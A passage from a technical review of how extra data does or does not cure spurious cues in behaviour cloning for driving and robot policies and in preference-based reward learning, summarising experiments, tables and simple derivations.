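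Datasets of both sizes came from the same scripted source, and the researchers averaged results over four independently drawn datasets of each size, so a biased or unlucky sample probably doesn't explain the reversal. Networks four times as large showed the same reversal. Park and Levine suggest that a policy that overfits a small dataset may follow the nearest recorded trajectory more closely and so stay near situations the expert visited, but they haven't confirmed this.

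The continuous stream of fresh demonstrations reaches about half a million at the default settings, far more than the older sweeps. A window of past states can do harm even at that size. Testing whether copying is the reason would require running the same stream with a control that keeps the longer input but removes what it reveals about past actions.

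## Evidence from driving and general-purpose robots

Driving researchers met a harmful cue without planting one, when they gave their policies a record of where the car had just been.

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy to imitate the automatic driver in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames. The policy saw an overhead sketch of nearby cars and pedestrians as well as the view through the windscreen. Some versions of the sketch also showed the path the car had just taken, or a road map. The researchers then tested each policy in eight places it had not seen in training, and the game's own driver took over whenever the car got stuck.

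| Overhead sketch | Held-out loss | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other road users only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| With the car's past path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| With a road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 4.12 |

Adding the past path lowered the loss considerably, and the typical probability that the policy gave to the expert's action rose from about 37 to 43 per cent. But the car drove only about half as far between interventions. Keeping north at the top of the sketch had a similar effect. The loss fell from 0.969 to 0.853, but the distance between interventions also fell, from 235.85 to 96.70.

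The map is a useful comparison because it's also an extra input, but it doesn't show what the car just did. Adding the map made the driving somewhat worse without improving the loss. Only the past path improved the policy's predictions while making its driving worse.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data, while de Haan and colleagues cite the same figures as evidence of causal confusion. Causal confusion fits better because, as in Pong, the lower held-out loss counts against ordinary overfitting. However, the experiment used only one dataset size, so it can't show whether more frames would have helped.

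### Cars that stop and don't start again

A driver who waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded at ten frames a second, produces 300 frames with a speed of zero and presses the accelerator only in the last one. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is therefore right in 299 of the 300 frames. A policy that learns this rule stops at the light and stays there after it turns green. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, call this the inertia problem. Removing speed from the inputs creates another problem, because the policy needs to know the car's speed to decide whether to brake and can't determine it from a single image.

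They recorded an automated expert in one town of a driving simulator and trained policies on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of its driving. Ten hours gave the best results in most scenarios. An episode counts as a success if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision, and these are the percentages for 10 and 100 hours:

| Test conditions | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Timeouts, 10 h | Timeouts, 100 h |
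|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather, empty streets | 97.33 | 96.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| New weather, empty streets | 98.67 | 98.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| New town, empty streets | 66.00 | 72.33 | 12.67 | 7.67 |
| New town and weather, empty streets | 90.67 | 55.33 | 4.00 | 42.00 |
| New town and weather, regular traffic | 56.67 | 42.67 | 6.00 | 28.00 |

In the new town with new weather, timeouts accounted for most of the drop in successes. Codevilla and colleagues also found that the share of episodes ending with the car standing still for at least eight seconds, without any attempt to accelerate, grew with the amount of training data.

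The new surroundings plausibly matter because a speed of zero is the same input in every town, whereas the image of a green light changes with the buildings around it, so a policy that fails to recognise the light can still use the speed.

It is harder to explain why more data made the problem worse, since more recordings from the same source should leave a cue as strong as before. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that the variety of the data grew too slowly compared with the most common behaviour. The larger dataset may also have allowed longer training, because they stopped training when the held-out error began to rise, which usually happens later with more data. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

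More data sometimes helped. In the new town with familiar weather, success rose slightly. When the researchers skipped pretraining the networks to recognise objects in photographs, success rates were highest with 100 hours of data, though still lower than pretrained networks achieved with less. The inertia problem still became more common in the networks without pretraining as the dataset grew, even though their overall success improved.

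Retraining the same network with different random seeds also changed its success rate, by up to 42 per cent in dense traffic. With pretraining, the rate varied by only 4 per cent on empty streets, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain a drop of 35 points.

As a partial remedy, the researchers also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would pick up visual signs of when cars move. This raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets in the new town and weather, but only from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

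### Hiding the past in half the examples

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), at the self-driving company Waymo, had far more data for *ChauffeurNet*, with about 30 million examples from some 60 days of real driving. Their policy's input included the car's positions over the previous eight seconds. They warn that such a policy may learn to stop at a stop sign only if those positions show the car already slowing down. Like the car that relied on its brake lamp, it would then never stop when driving by itself.

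To prevent this, they erased the trail from half the training examples and left only the current position, so the policy had to learn the reason for stopping from the scene. They also discarded long stretches when the car stood still, which should weaken the cue that causes the inertia problem.

The resulting clone stopped properly at signs and red lights in simulation. But it hit a parked car in about half of the tests that required steering around one, and it never recovered when it started off-centre before a bend. Bansal and colleagues concluded that 30 million examples were "still not enough".

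This conclusion concerns covariate shift more than causal confusion. The recordings rarely showed a car already out of position, so even a policy that ignored the trail would have had few examples of how to recover. The researchers added artificially displaced trajectories and penalised collisions and leaving the road. Their final policy recovered in every off-centre test and hit the parked car in only 10 per cent of cases. However, it predicted ordinary recorded driving less accurately than the clone. All the policies they compared had trained with the trail partly erased, so the results don't show how much the erasing contributed.

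These experiments are too old to show how well automated cars drive today. They remain useful because the sets of recordings were large for their time and already contained the cue.

### A million episodes from many laboratories

Developers of general-purpose robots often pool recordings from many laboratories. The largest open pool, Open X-Embodiment, contains over a million episodes. Many policies trained on it are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements.

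Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this pool to put a spoon on a towel, a task in the pool. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different laboratory's recordings. Presumably the scene looked more like that laboratory, and the policies chose the task by the scene rather than the instruction.

To see how this could happen, Xing and colleagues compared the opening images of episodes from 27 parts of the pool. Images within each part were much more alike than those in standard photograph collections, and images from different parts hardly overlapped. Even DROID, a dataset built for variety, was several orders of magnitude less varied than the photograph collections on their measure.

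If each laboratory films its own tasks with its own fixed camera, the background identifies the laboratory, which narrows down the task. Adding a hundred more such laboratories would add trajectories and variety, but the background would still predict the task well.

What weakens the link is overlap. The previous section gave a formula for the link between viewpoint and task in a dataset with two separate parts. When the parts overlap, the link is at most

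1 − C / (C + 4 − O)

where C is again the variety within the parts and O measures how much they share, from 0 for nothing to 4 for everything. With C at 8, the limit is one-third if the parts share nothing. If they share all their viewpoints but none of their tasks, O is 2 and the limit falls to one-fifth. The true link may be lower still, and it is zero if both parts use every viewpoint equally often.

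Xing and colleagues point out that newer policies such as π₀.₅ and Gemini Robotics largely avoid the pool and use recordings in which the developers deliberately vary some factors and fix others. This is weak evidence, since those policies also differ from older ones in many other ways. Xing and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't identified which cues a policy trained on the whole pool relies on. Their evidence that fragmentation causes the fault comes from smaller controlled experiments.

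### Robots that ignore the instruction

If the scene alone shows which task to do, a policy can succeed without using the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, after changing one aspect of the task at a time. Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting position often greatly reduced performance. π₀'s success rate fell from 94.2 per cent to 15.8 per cent with the camera moved and to 6.6 per cent with a different starting position. Rewording the instruction did less harm than most other changes, which could mean that the models handled language well or that they hardly used it.

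Fei and colleagues therefore left the instruction blank. One of the best models, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as before on tasks that involve picking out an object, and got much worse only on long tasks. They then kept the scene and changed the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce where the demonstrations had always involved the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to reach for the original object.

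Picking up the soup after a blank instruction doesn't by itself prove that anything is wrong, because it's a sensible guess if every demonstration in that scene involves the soup. How well such guesses work depends on the data. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A modified version of π₀ still succeeded on 96.2 per cent of the object tasks, where the scene is enough to identify the task, but on only 5.4 per cent of a set of tasks in which different goals share the same scene.

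Changing the goal does reveal a fault that more demonstrations of the same kind can't remove. The rules "pick up what the instruction names" and "pick up the soup in this scene" fit every recording equally well, just as the hazard and the brake lamp predicted braking equally well when they agreed in every frame. Demonstrations in which someone asks for the tomato sauce in the same scene would distinguish the two rules.

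### More trajectories or more variation

Fei and colleagues also generated over 20,000 successful trajectories with varied scenes and continued training OpenVLA-OFT on them. The model's success rate on their LIBERO-Plus benchmark rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. It rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent when the starting position was changed.

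The number of trajectories and their variety both grew, so their effects can't be cleanly separated. The uneven gains suggest that variety accounted for much of the improvement, because repetition alone is unlikely to have helped four times as much with the camera as with the starting position. A better comparison would use the same number of trajectories without the variation. Xing and colleagues came closer to that when they redrew existing recordings from another viewpoint and success rose without new demonstrations.

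With reworded instructions, success rose from 81.0 to 85.8 per cent. This doesn't show that the robot had begun to follow instructions. Rewording leaves the goal unchanged, so a robot that always does the usual task in each scene would still succeed.

Most of the 2025 scores are already out of date. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a world action model, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. After training on the official demonstrations, the model succeeded on 87.8 per cent of LIBERO-Plus, compared with 85.7 per cent for π₀.₅. With changed starting positions, it succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time, compared with 30.3 per cent for the model trained by Fei and colleagues. Much of the weakness that seemed in 2025 to come from the data therefore probably came from the models or their training. The new model still has trouble with changed viewpoints and large rearrangements. It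 scored 91.2 per cent on reworded instructions, but this again doesn't show what it would do if asked for the tomato sauce.

### A correction module that becomes a clone

The cue can also enter through the design of the system, as it did in the correction module that Guo and colleagues added to a frozen robot model. The proof that the module becomes a clone if it receives the model's action takes one line of algebra. The robot executes the sum of the frozen model's action b and the module's output m. If the operator performs h instead, the module's target is h − b and its error is

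m − (h − b) = (b + m) − h

The right-hand side is the error of a clone that outputs b + m and is trained to match the operator. If the module receives b as an input, we can turn any such clone into a correction by subtracting b, and any correction into a clone by adding b. The two have the same error on every training example, so finding the best correction is the same problem as finding the best clone, for any number of takeovers.

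Suppose a plug has to move 13 millimetres to the left. The frozen model proposes 10 on one attempt and 7 on another, so the correct adjustments are 3 and 6. Each is 13 minus the model's proposal. A module that learns this rule has learned where the operator would put the plug, and the final movement no longer depends on what the frozen model proposes. The module has to learn this in the situations where the much larger model failed.

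Instead of b, Guo and colleagues gave the module only the length of the model's proposed step, along with the camera images, the robot's position and the time. They also penalised large corrections so that the module would mostly leave the model's actions unchanged where nobody had taken over.

The fix seems to depend on the module being small. The proof requires only that the module can work out b, which comes from the same images and robot position that the module receives. For a single task, if the frozen model always responds to the same inputs in the same way, a large enough module could calculate b itself and cancel it as before. Withholding b makes the shortcut harder, but not impossible. This puts the case closer to Spencer's diagnosis of limited data and limited models than it would appear from the theorem alone.

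The thermal-pad success rates given earlier (57.5 per cent for the frozen model alone, 95 with the module and 40 when the module received b) are consistent with 40 trials per setting, which would mean 23, 38 and 16 successes. If so, withholding b clearly helped, but chance could explain why the module with b did worse than the frozen model alone. When the module with b failed, the gripper often hovered over the target and moved back and forth until time ran out.

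Removing b accounted for only part of the improvement. The researchers also corrected the training targets for the operator's slow hand movements, and without that correction the success rate was 77.5 per cent.

On the real socket-insertion task, the module raised success from 10 to 53.3 per cent. HG-DAgger, which adds the operator's takeovers to the training set and retrains the whole model, reached only 20 per cent with the same two hours of human work. These figures are rough because each method had only 30 trials, but the way training used the new data evidently mattered a great deal.

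### A language model in control of the arm

Guo and colleagues also report that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra reached 99.6 per cent on LIBERO-Plus "with prompt engineering alone". That score is for a single task, putting a mug into a microwave with changed camera and starting positions, so it is not strong evidence that broad pretraining makes these problems disappear. The prompts also described where human operators had taken over and handed back control, so the model received new information from an expert.

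GPT-6 Astra's score of 94.8 per cent on the same task before any takeovers is more impressive. The researchers chose the task because π₀.₅ did badly on it even after training on the benchmark.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) gives a broader comparison on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, ahead of 40 robot policies, the best of which was DM0.5. The table gives success rates in per cent.

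| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22.48 | 19.34 |
| Generalisation | 30.50 | 10.95 |
| Open tasks | 31.00 | 2.08 |
| Memory | 38.67 | 47.44 |
| Long tasks | 8.25 | 19.50 |
| Precision | 4.00 | 16.75 |

GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks where cues specific to the demonstrations are most likely to harm a robot policy's performance, and worst on tasks that require fine movement. We would expect this pattern if training on very varied material breaks the link between a laboratory's background and its tasks. But GPT-6 Astra also differs from DM0.5 in size, training method and how it controls the arm, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of varied data. Broad training also isn't enough by itself, since the older general-purpose model GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 0.88 per cent of the same tasks.

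### Diffusion policies and long histories

Many current robot policies are diffusion policies, which refine random numbers step by step into a sequence of actions. Their actions may depend too little on earlier ones, the opposite of the driving clones' problem. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a small network could predict each action from the one before it, similar to the test Wen's group used for copying. Older policies that output a single best guess were more predictable than the expert, which is the usual sign of copying. Diffusion policies were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable.

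Torne and colleagues then trained the policies to reproduce their past actions as well as predict future ones. This brought predictability close to the expert's level and improved success by over 60 per cent on average, even though anyone worried about latching would expect it to do harm. On some tasks that require memory, success reached 80 per cent where earlier methods had failed completely.

Their measure has a weakness, because a policy can be hard to predict without ignoring its past. For example, a diffusion policy would be hard to predict if it picked at random between two good ways around an obstacle, then picked again a moment later. Still, diffusion policies got worse when given a history and the older policies did not, so copying can't be the general reason histories hurt performance.

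*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that more of the same data can help. The researchers trained nearly 200 policies with short or long histories, using half the number of demonstrations a developer would typically have, the typical number, or twice that number. With the smallest datasets, a long history lowered success at fitting a square part onto a peg and at pushing a T-shaped block. The gap shrank as the data grew, and on the peg task it was no longer statistically significant with the largest dataset. On an easy lifting task, there was no gap at any dataset size.

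Agarwal and colleagues also looked at how the policies failed. In one task the robot pushes a block to the centre of the table and later has to return it to where it started, which requires a policy with a long history. With few demonstrations, the long-history policies mostly failed at the pushing, but those that managed it usually returned the block to the right side. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the failures came from ordinary overfitting, followed by covariate shift. One type of network did very badly with long histories. Torne's group had used that type, which may partly explain the poor reputation of long histories.

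These findings are consistent with the results on hidden information. The block's starting position is visible early in the episode, so a long enough history contains everything the expert needed. In Vuorio's experiments, the clones could not see what the expert knew, and unlimited demonstrations didn't help them.

The findings are harder to reconcile with those of Park and Levine, whose policies could still do worse when given a window of past states, even with an unlimited supply of new demonstrations. The two groups used different tasks and networks, and a fourfold range of dataset sizes is too narrow to show what would happen with much more data. Agarwal and colleagues note that no one has yet rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

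## Why more preference data can leave a reward model relying on the wrong feature

A comparison shows only which of two options a labeller picked, whereas a demonstration shows what an expert did at every step. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) that each comparison carries at most one bit of information, and that any feature that differs between the options could explain the choice. A developer can therefore collect many comparisons without learning why labellers chose the options they did.

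### How a wrong weight survives unlimited data

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy gives the reward that any policy π implies, which is β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy to the labellers' choices.

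Moya and colleagues use a simplified model in which the implied reward is a weighted sum of features. Some features determine how good a response is, while others, such as length, merely accompany quality in the training data. They assume that labellers would make the same choices if length changed but quality didn't, so the correct weight on length is zero.

In an invented example with two features, the responses in each pair differ by one unit in quality and one unit in length. Let q be the winner's quality minus the loser's, and l the winner's length minus the loser's, so q and l are each either +1 or −1. Let μ_q and μ_l be their averages over all pairs, and ρ the average of q times l.

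Before training, the implied rewards are equal in every pair, so every pair has the same influence, and the first training step changes the weights in proportion to μ_q and μ_l. As the weights grow, pairs that the policy already ranks correctly lose influence. If the differences in reward stay small, the weights settle where

w_q + ρ · w_l = 2μ_q and ρ · w_q + w_l = 2μ_l

Here w_q and w_l are the implied rewards for one more unit of quality and of length. Solving for length gives

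w_l = 2(μ_l − ρ · μ_q) / (1 − ρ²)

The number of comparisons doesn't appear in this formula. Moya and colleagues identify two ways w_l can differ from zero. Winners may be longer than losers on average, which makes μ_l positive. Or length may correlate with quality, so that ρ isn't zero and some of the weight meant for quality goes to length. Throughout the table, the winner is the better response in 60 per cent of pairs, so μ_q is 0.2.

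| Pairs where the better response is longer | Pairs where the winner is longer | Reward for quality | Reward for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 75% | 55% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 75% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

When length and quality are uncorrelated, length can earn half as much reward as quality even if longer responses win only slightly more often than shorter ones. When better responses are usually longer but longer responses win no more often, the policy learns to penalise length, because this pattern could only arise if shorter responses did better at equal quality.

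In the last row, the reward for length is as large as the reward for quality. With β at 0.1, a reward of 0.27 multiplies the odds of a longer response over an equally good shorter one by about 14.

### Labellers who ignore length

The third row is an exception. Length correlates with quality, and winners tend to be longer, but the reward for length is exactly zero. In these data, labellers pick the better response 60 per cent of the time, whether it is the longer or the shorter one. Labellers who ignore length would produce this pattern, and DPO then finds the right weights given enough comparisons.

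Moya and colleagues allow for such cases by stating that the weight on spurious features is "generically" nonzero. The exception occurs whenever the labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward is a weighted sum of the recorded features, so it isn't a rare coincidence. The fitted model then has the correct form, so ordinary statistical theory guarantees that it converges on the truth. These are essentially the conditions under which Spencer and colleagues expect cloning to work.

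Correlation alone is therefore not enough for the fault to persist. In the last row of the table, labellers pick the better response 63 per cent of the time when it is longer but only 50 per cent of the time when it is shorter, so something other than recorded quality must make them more likely to pick longer responses. If they don't care about length itself, the cause could be an unrecorded aspect of quality that tends to accompany length, such as thoroughness.

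The reward can also have the wrong shape. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a summary by the same team, states that a reward model can rely on the wrong feature even when the labels match true quality perfectly. Suppose the better response always wins, by one unit of quality in half the pairs and by three in the other half. The winner is one unit longer in 80 per cent of pairs and one unit shorter in the rest. The same method gives rewards of about 0.72 for quality and 0.34 for length. A narrow win is as certain as a wide one, but a reward proportional to quality gives the narrow win a smaller margin, and length makes up part of the difference.

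These figures are rough because the differences in reward are no longer small. Quality alone ranks every pair correctly, so if training continued indefinitely, the weight on length would become negligible compared with the weight on quality. Developers normally stop training long before that. In this example, the remedy would be more training rather than more comparisons.

A wrong weight on length does little harm if the relation between length and quality stays the same as in training. Moya and colleagues divide the loss of performance under changed conditions into an estimation error, which shrinks with more comparisons, and a shift term, which doesn't. A policy that has learned to write longer answers can itself change how length relates to quality.

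The researchers also tested this on a small neural network whose inputs were a random nonlinear mixture of the quality and spurious features. When they reversed the correlation for testing, the network ranked about 25 per cent of pairs correctly. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the network was relying on the spurious features. Its accuracy stayed near 25 per cent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons.

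That 64-fold increase had no visible benefit, which is stronger evidence than most sweeps on cloned policies provide. Adding randomly labeled pairs of equally good responses did help. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), by Moya, Matlia and colleagues, studies which of these pairs to add.

The evidence from a real language model is narrower. Moya and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby had a correlation of 0.99 with the right answer. The model chose correctly 92 per cent of the time under the training conditions, 74 per cent without the correlation and 64 per cent with it reversed. Much of this drop could be explained by how few training pairs had cues that disagreed.

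### Overlap between features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask what would guarantee that preference data reveal the true rewards. They model the prompt and two responses as a treatment given to a labeller, and the labeller's choice as the outcome. The guarantee requires that the recorded choice is the labeller's real preference, that no hidden factor influences both the texts a labeller sees and the choice they make, and that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

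No dataset could contain every possible text, so a weaker condition replaces the last one. It assumes that a limited set of features, such as correctness, tone and length, captures everything that matters to the labeller, and it requires every combination of these features to occur in the data. This requirement is called overlap and is the same idea as full support. If all this holds, the difference in reward between any two responses to a prompt is identifiable.

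The guarantee implies that even a very strong correlation does no lasting harm, but it assumes that the features leave nothing out and that the model can take any shape. It need not contradict Moya and colleagues, because the examples of persistent reliance break one of those assumptions. A hidden aspect of quality breaks the first, and a reward that has to be a weighted sum may break the second.

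Overlap can be poor even when nothing is hidden. Complete answers usually need more words, so data may contain few responses that are both complete and concise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of poor overlap with UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written responses with separate ratings for several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, withheld both ratings from the reward model, and selected training sets with different correlations between the two ratings. The table gives the percentage of new comparisons that the reward model ranked correctly.

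| Correlation in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with the same correlation | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Tested with a negative correlation | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

Ordinary test accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy under the negative correlation fell steadily. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the drop at 0.6 is realistic. The training correlation doesn't account for the whole gap, since accuracy was already five points lower on the negatively correlated test when the training ratings were uncorrelated.

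Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical problem that unlimited data would solve. We can estimate how much data it might take by assuming that the differences in ratings between the two responses follow a normal distribution. The two ratings then favour different responses in half of the pairs when they are uncorrelated, but in only 14 per cent when the correlation is 0.9. At that correlation, a developer would need about three and a half times as many comparisons to get the same number of informative ones, and probably more to learn as much from them, because the differences in those pairs also tend to be smaller. The experiment didn't vary the size of the dataset, so it doesn't show whether extra comparisons would help in practice.

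### Labellers with different purposes

The condition about hidden factors is easy to violate, because the person who labels two responses often wrote the prompt too. Medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and may also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on all users might then predict that everyone who asks a specialised question prefers technical answers.

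Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a case like this with a dataset from Anthropic. In one part, people asked for assistance and chose the more helpful response. In the other, people tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the less harmful response. A later version adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as how helpful the responses to a provocative prompt are. With these labels, the researchers could control how closely the labeller's purpose matched the type of prompt.

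The reward models all received the labeller's purpose as an input. When purpose and prompt type always matched in training, as in the original data, three designs were highly accurate on familiar combinations but ranked fewer than 55 per cent of pairs correctly on combinations they had never seen. Accuracy on these combinations improved as the training data included more of them. The two designs that separate the features of the text from the labeller's purpose did better than the simplest one, but they still needed some examples in which purpose and prompt type did not match.

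More data from the original source wouldn't have supplied those examples, but asking people to judge randomly assigned prompts would have, even in a dataset of the same size.

Collecting real data is harder than this test because developers often don't know what a labeller was trying to achieve. If they leave the purpose out, the reward model has to treat differences between groups of people as though they were differences between texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking labellers for their reasons or inferring their purposes from earlier interactions.

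### Robots trained on up to 52,326 comparisons

Tien and colleagues varied the number of comparisons in experiments with three simulated robots: the feeding robot described earlier, a robot that scratches an itch on a patient's arm, and Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target. A simulated labeller always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. The researchers compared policies trained on the fitted reward with policies trained on the true one. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs, and the reward model's test accuracy with the largest dataset.

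| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | True reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4.0 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 82.7 | 96.6 |
| Feeding | 5.7 | 43.7 | 60.3 | 99.0 | 97.6 |
| Itch scratching | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 97.0 | 92.8 |

Tien and colleagues conclude that preference learning fails to find a good reward for these tasks even with more data. That conclusion is fair for Reacher and itch scratching, but success at feeding rose more than tenfold. The feeding robot still fell far short of the one trained on the true reward, though these three figures don't suggest that it had stopped improving.

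The datasets also grew less than the number of comparisons suggests. The researchers compared every pair of trajectories in each set, so 40, 120 and 324 trajectories gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. A 67-fold increase in comparisons came from only about eight times as many trajectories. More comparisons among the same trajectories don't show what happens in situations those trajectories don't cover, so the experiment is a weaker test of large datasets than it first appears.

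On all three tasks, the fitted reward was higher for the failing policy than for the good one, so poor policy training did not cause the failures. With the largest Reacher dataset, the failing policy scored 45.0 on the fitted reward and the good one 3.4, although their true scores were −42.7 and −5.6.

That Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it as fast as possible. Speed has no effect on the true reward, which depends only on the distance to the target and how much force the arm uses. But fast states in the training data had slightly higher rewards than slow ones, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected its rankings on the test trajectories, because no arm moved very fast in them. The policy then reached speeds far outside the data, where the speed term outweighed everything else in the learned reward.

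The feeding robot had a different problem. The spoon's position is a relevant feature, but the reward model learned the wrong relationship between that position and reward. Training on trajectories that overshoot the mouth would correct this. The larger datasets may have contained more of these trajectories, which could explain why feeding improved.

The itch-scratching robot kept its tool near the right place while turning the last section of its arm in circles. To earn the true reward for scratching, it had to touch the target, move the point of contact by a minimum distance and keep the force below a limit. The reward model received all the measurements needed to tell whether the robot had done this, but it relied on two of the arm's joint movements. More comparisons, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs didn't solve the problem. Adding one input that indicated whether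 a scratch had taken place greatly improved performance.

A lack of information does not easily explain that result, since the new input could be computed from the old ones. Apparently, a combination of a few rough correlates was easier for the network to learn than the actual rule. A much larger dataset might eventually change that, but adding comparisons from the same robot is an inefficient way to teach the rule when one well-chosen input makes it easy to learn.

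More comparisons did correct the reward model for a fourth robot, HalfCheetah. The model rated a poor policy above a good one when trained on 780 comparisons, rated the two about equally with 7,140, and rated the good one clearly higher with 52,326. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task being simple, since the reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the model's inputs. The policy trained with the largest dataset still succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, but because of a problem in training the policy, not in the reward model.

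### Irrelevant inputs, noisy labels and missing inputs

Tien and colleagues then changed the conditions one at a time. On Reacher, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds. Removing them all greatly improved performance and slightly raised accuracy on held-out comparisons. The comparisons therefore contained some evidence that speed was irrelevant, but the fitted model didn't fully reflect it. On feeding, removing the irrelevant inputs made little difference, as we would expect when the faulty cue is a relevant measurement.

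Two imperfect simulated labellers led to far worse policies than a perfect labeller did, even though their reward models were at least as accurate on the held-out test comparisons. One labeller chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the other skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad. Skipping those pairs removes comparisons that show how one kind of failure differs from another, which the reward model needs once a policy starts to explore.

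With the random labeller, a larger dataset made performance worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed just under 3 per cent. Tien and colleagues don't explain why, but the result shows that a fixed rate of errors doesn't necessarily become harmless as the dataset grows.

Missing inputs did the most harm. In one version of the feeding task, a policy trained with a fully informed reward model succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the information about where the food was, success fell to 4.0 per cent. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same limited inputs succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time when it was trained on the true reward. The robot could evidently do the task without that information, but its reward model couldn't learn what the labeller valued.

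The reward model lacked information about the food, just as the drone couldn't record the tail light. The model instead put more weight on a joint angle and on the distance between spoon and mouth.

### Two cubes that differ in size and colour

Hwang and colleagues built a case in which a spurious cue, colour, perfectly predicts which cube is larger within each task. In the first task, a simulated robot sees two cubes and has to pick up the larger one. In every training comparison for this task, the larger cube is red and the smaller one is blue. In the second task, the robot has to place the larger cube in a bin, and the larger cube is always blue. They trained one reward model on both tasks and then tested it with the colours swapped.

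They also gave some of their models a short sentence stating the reason for each choice, such as "the cube is larger". An existing language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, which serves as a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories. The method splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. The reward model is then trained to predict the labeller's choice from the part along that direction.

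The strict version of the method also pushes the remainders of the two trajectories to have the same reward, so that colour can't influence the choice through them. A looser version only pushes the part linked to the reason to matter more than the remainder. The comparison methods are a standard model without reasons and a simpler method that trains the model to predict the reason as well. The table gives the percentage of comparisons ranked correctly after the colour swap.

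| Task and method | 200 comparisons | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, standard model | 57.3 | 62.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Pick, reason as extra prediction | 54.0 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 76.0 |
| Pick, strict split by reason | 73.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 91.3 |
| Pick, looser split by reason | 54.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 79.3 |
| Place, standard model | 66.7 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 76.7 |
| Place, reason as extra prediction | 73.3 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
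| Place, strict split by reason | 74.7 | 84.7 | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| Place, looser split by reason | 77.3 | 79.3 | 80.7 | 80.7 |

Hwang and colleagues write that the methods without the split "quickly hit a performance ceiling" because extra samples only reinforce their reliance on colour. The table, which lists accuracy by the number of comparisons per task, doesn't support this very well. On the picking task, the standard model did best with the most data, and its accuracy rose by 12 points over the whole range. On the placing task, its accuracy rose by 15 points and then fell by 5.

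Every figure is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests each is based on 150 rankings, perhaps 50 test pairs for each of three trained models. Chance would then produce errors of about 4 percentage points, so the final drop on the placing task could easily be noise, but the overall rise on the picking task probably isn't. There may be a ceiling beyond 2,000 comparisons, but four dataset sizes spanning a tenfold range are too few to locate it.

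The theoretical case for a ceiling is stronger than the evidence from the table, but neither is conclusive. Two rules fit all the comparisons. One chooses the larger cube, and the other chooses the red cube when picking and the blue cube when placing. No number of comparisons from the same two tasks can rule out the colour rule. Which rule training favours depends on the model, and in this experiment training seems to have shifted somewhat towards the size rule as the data grew.

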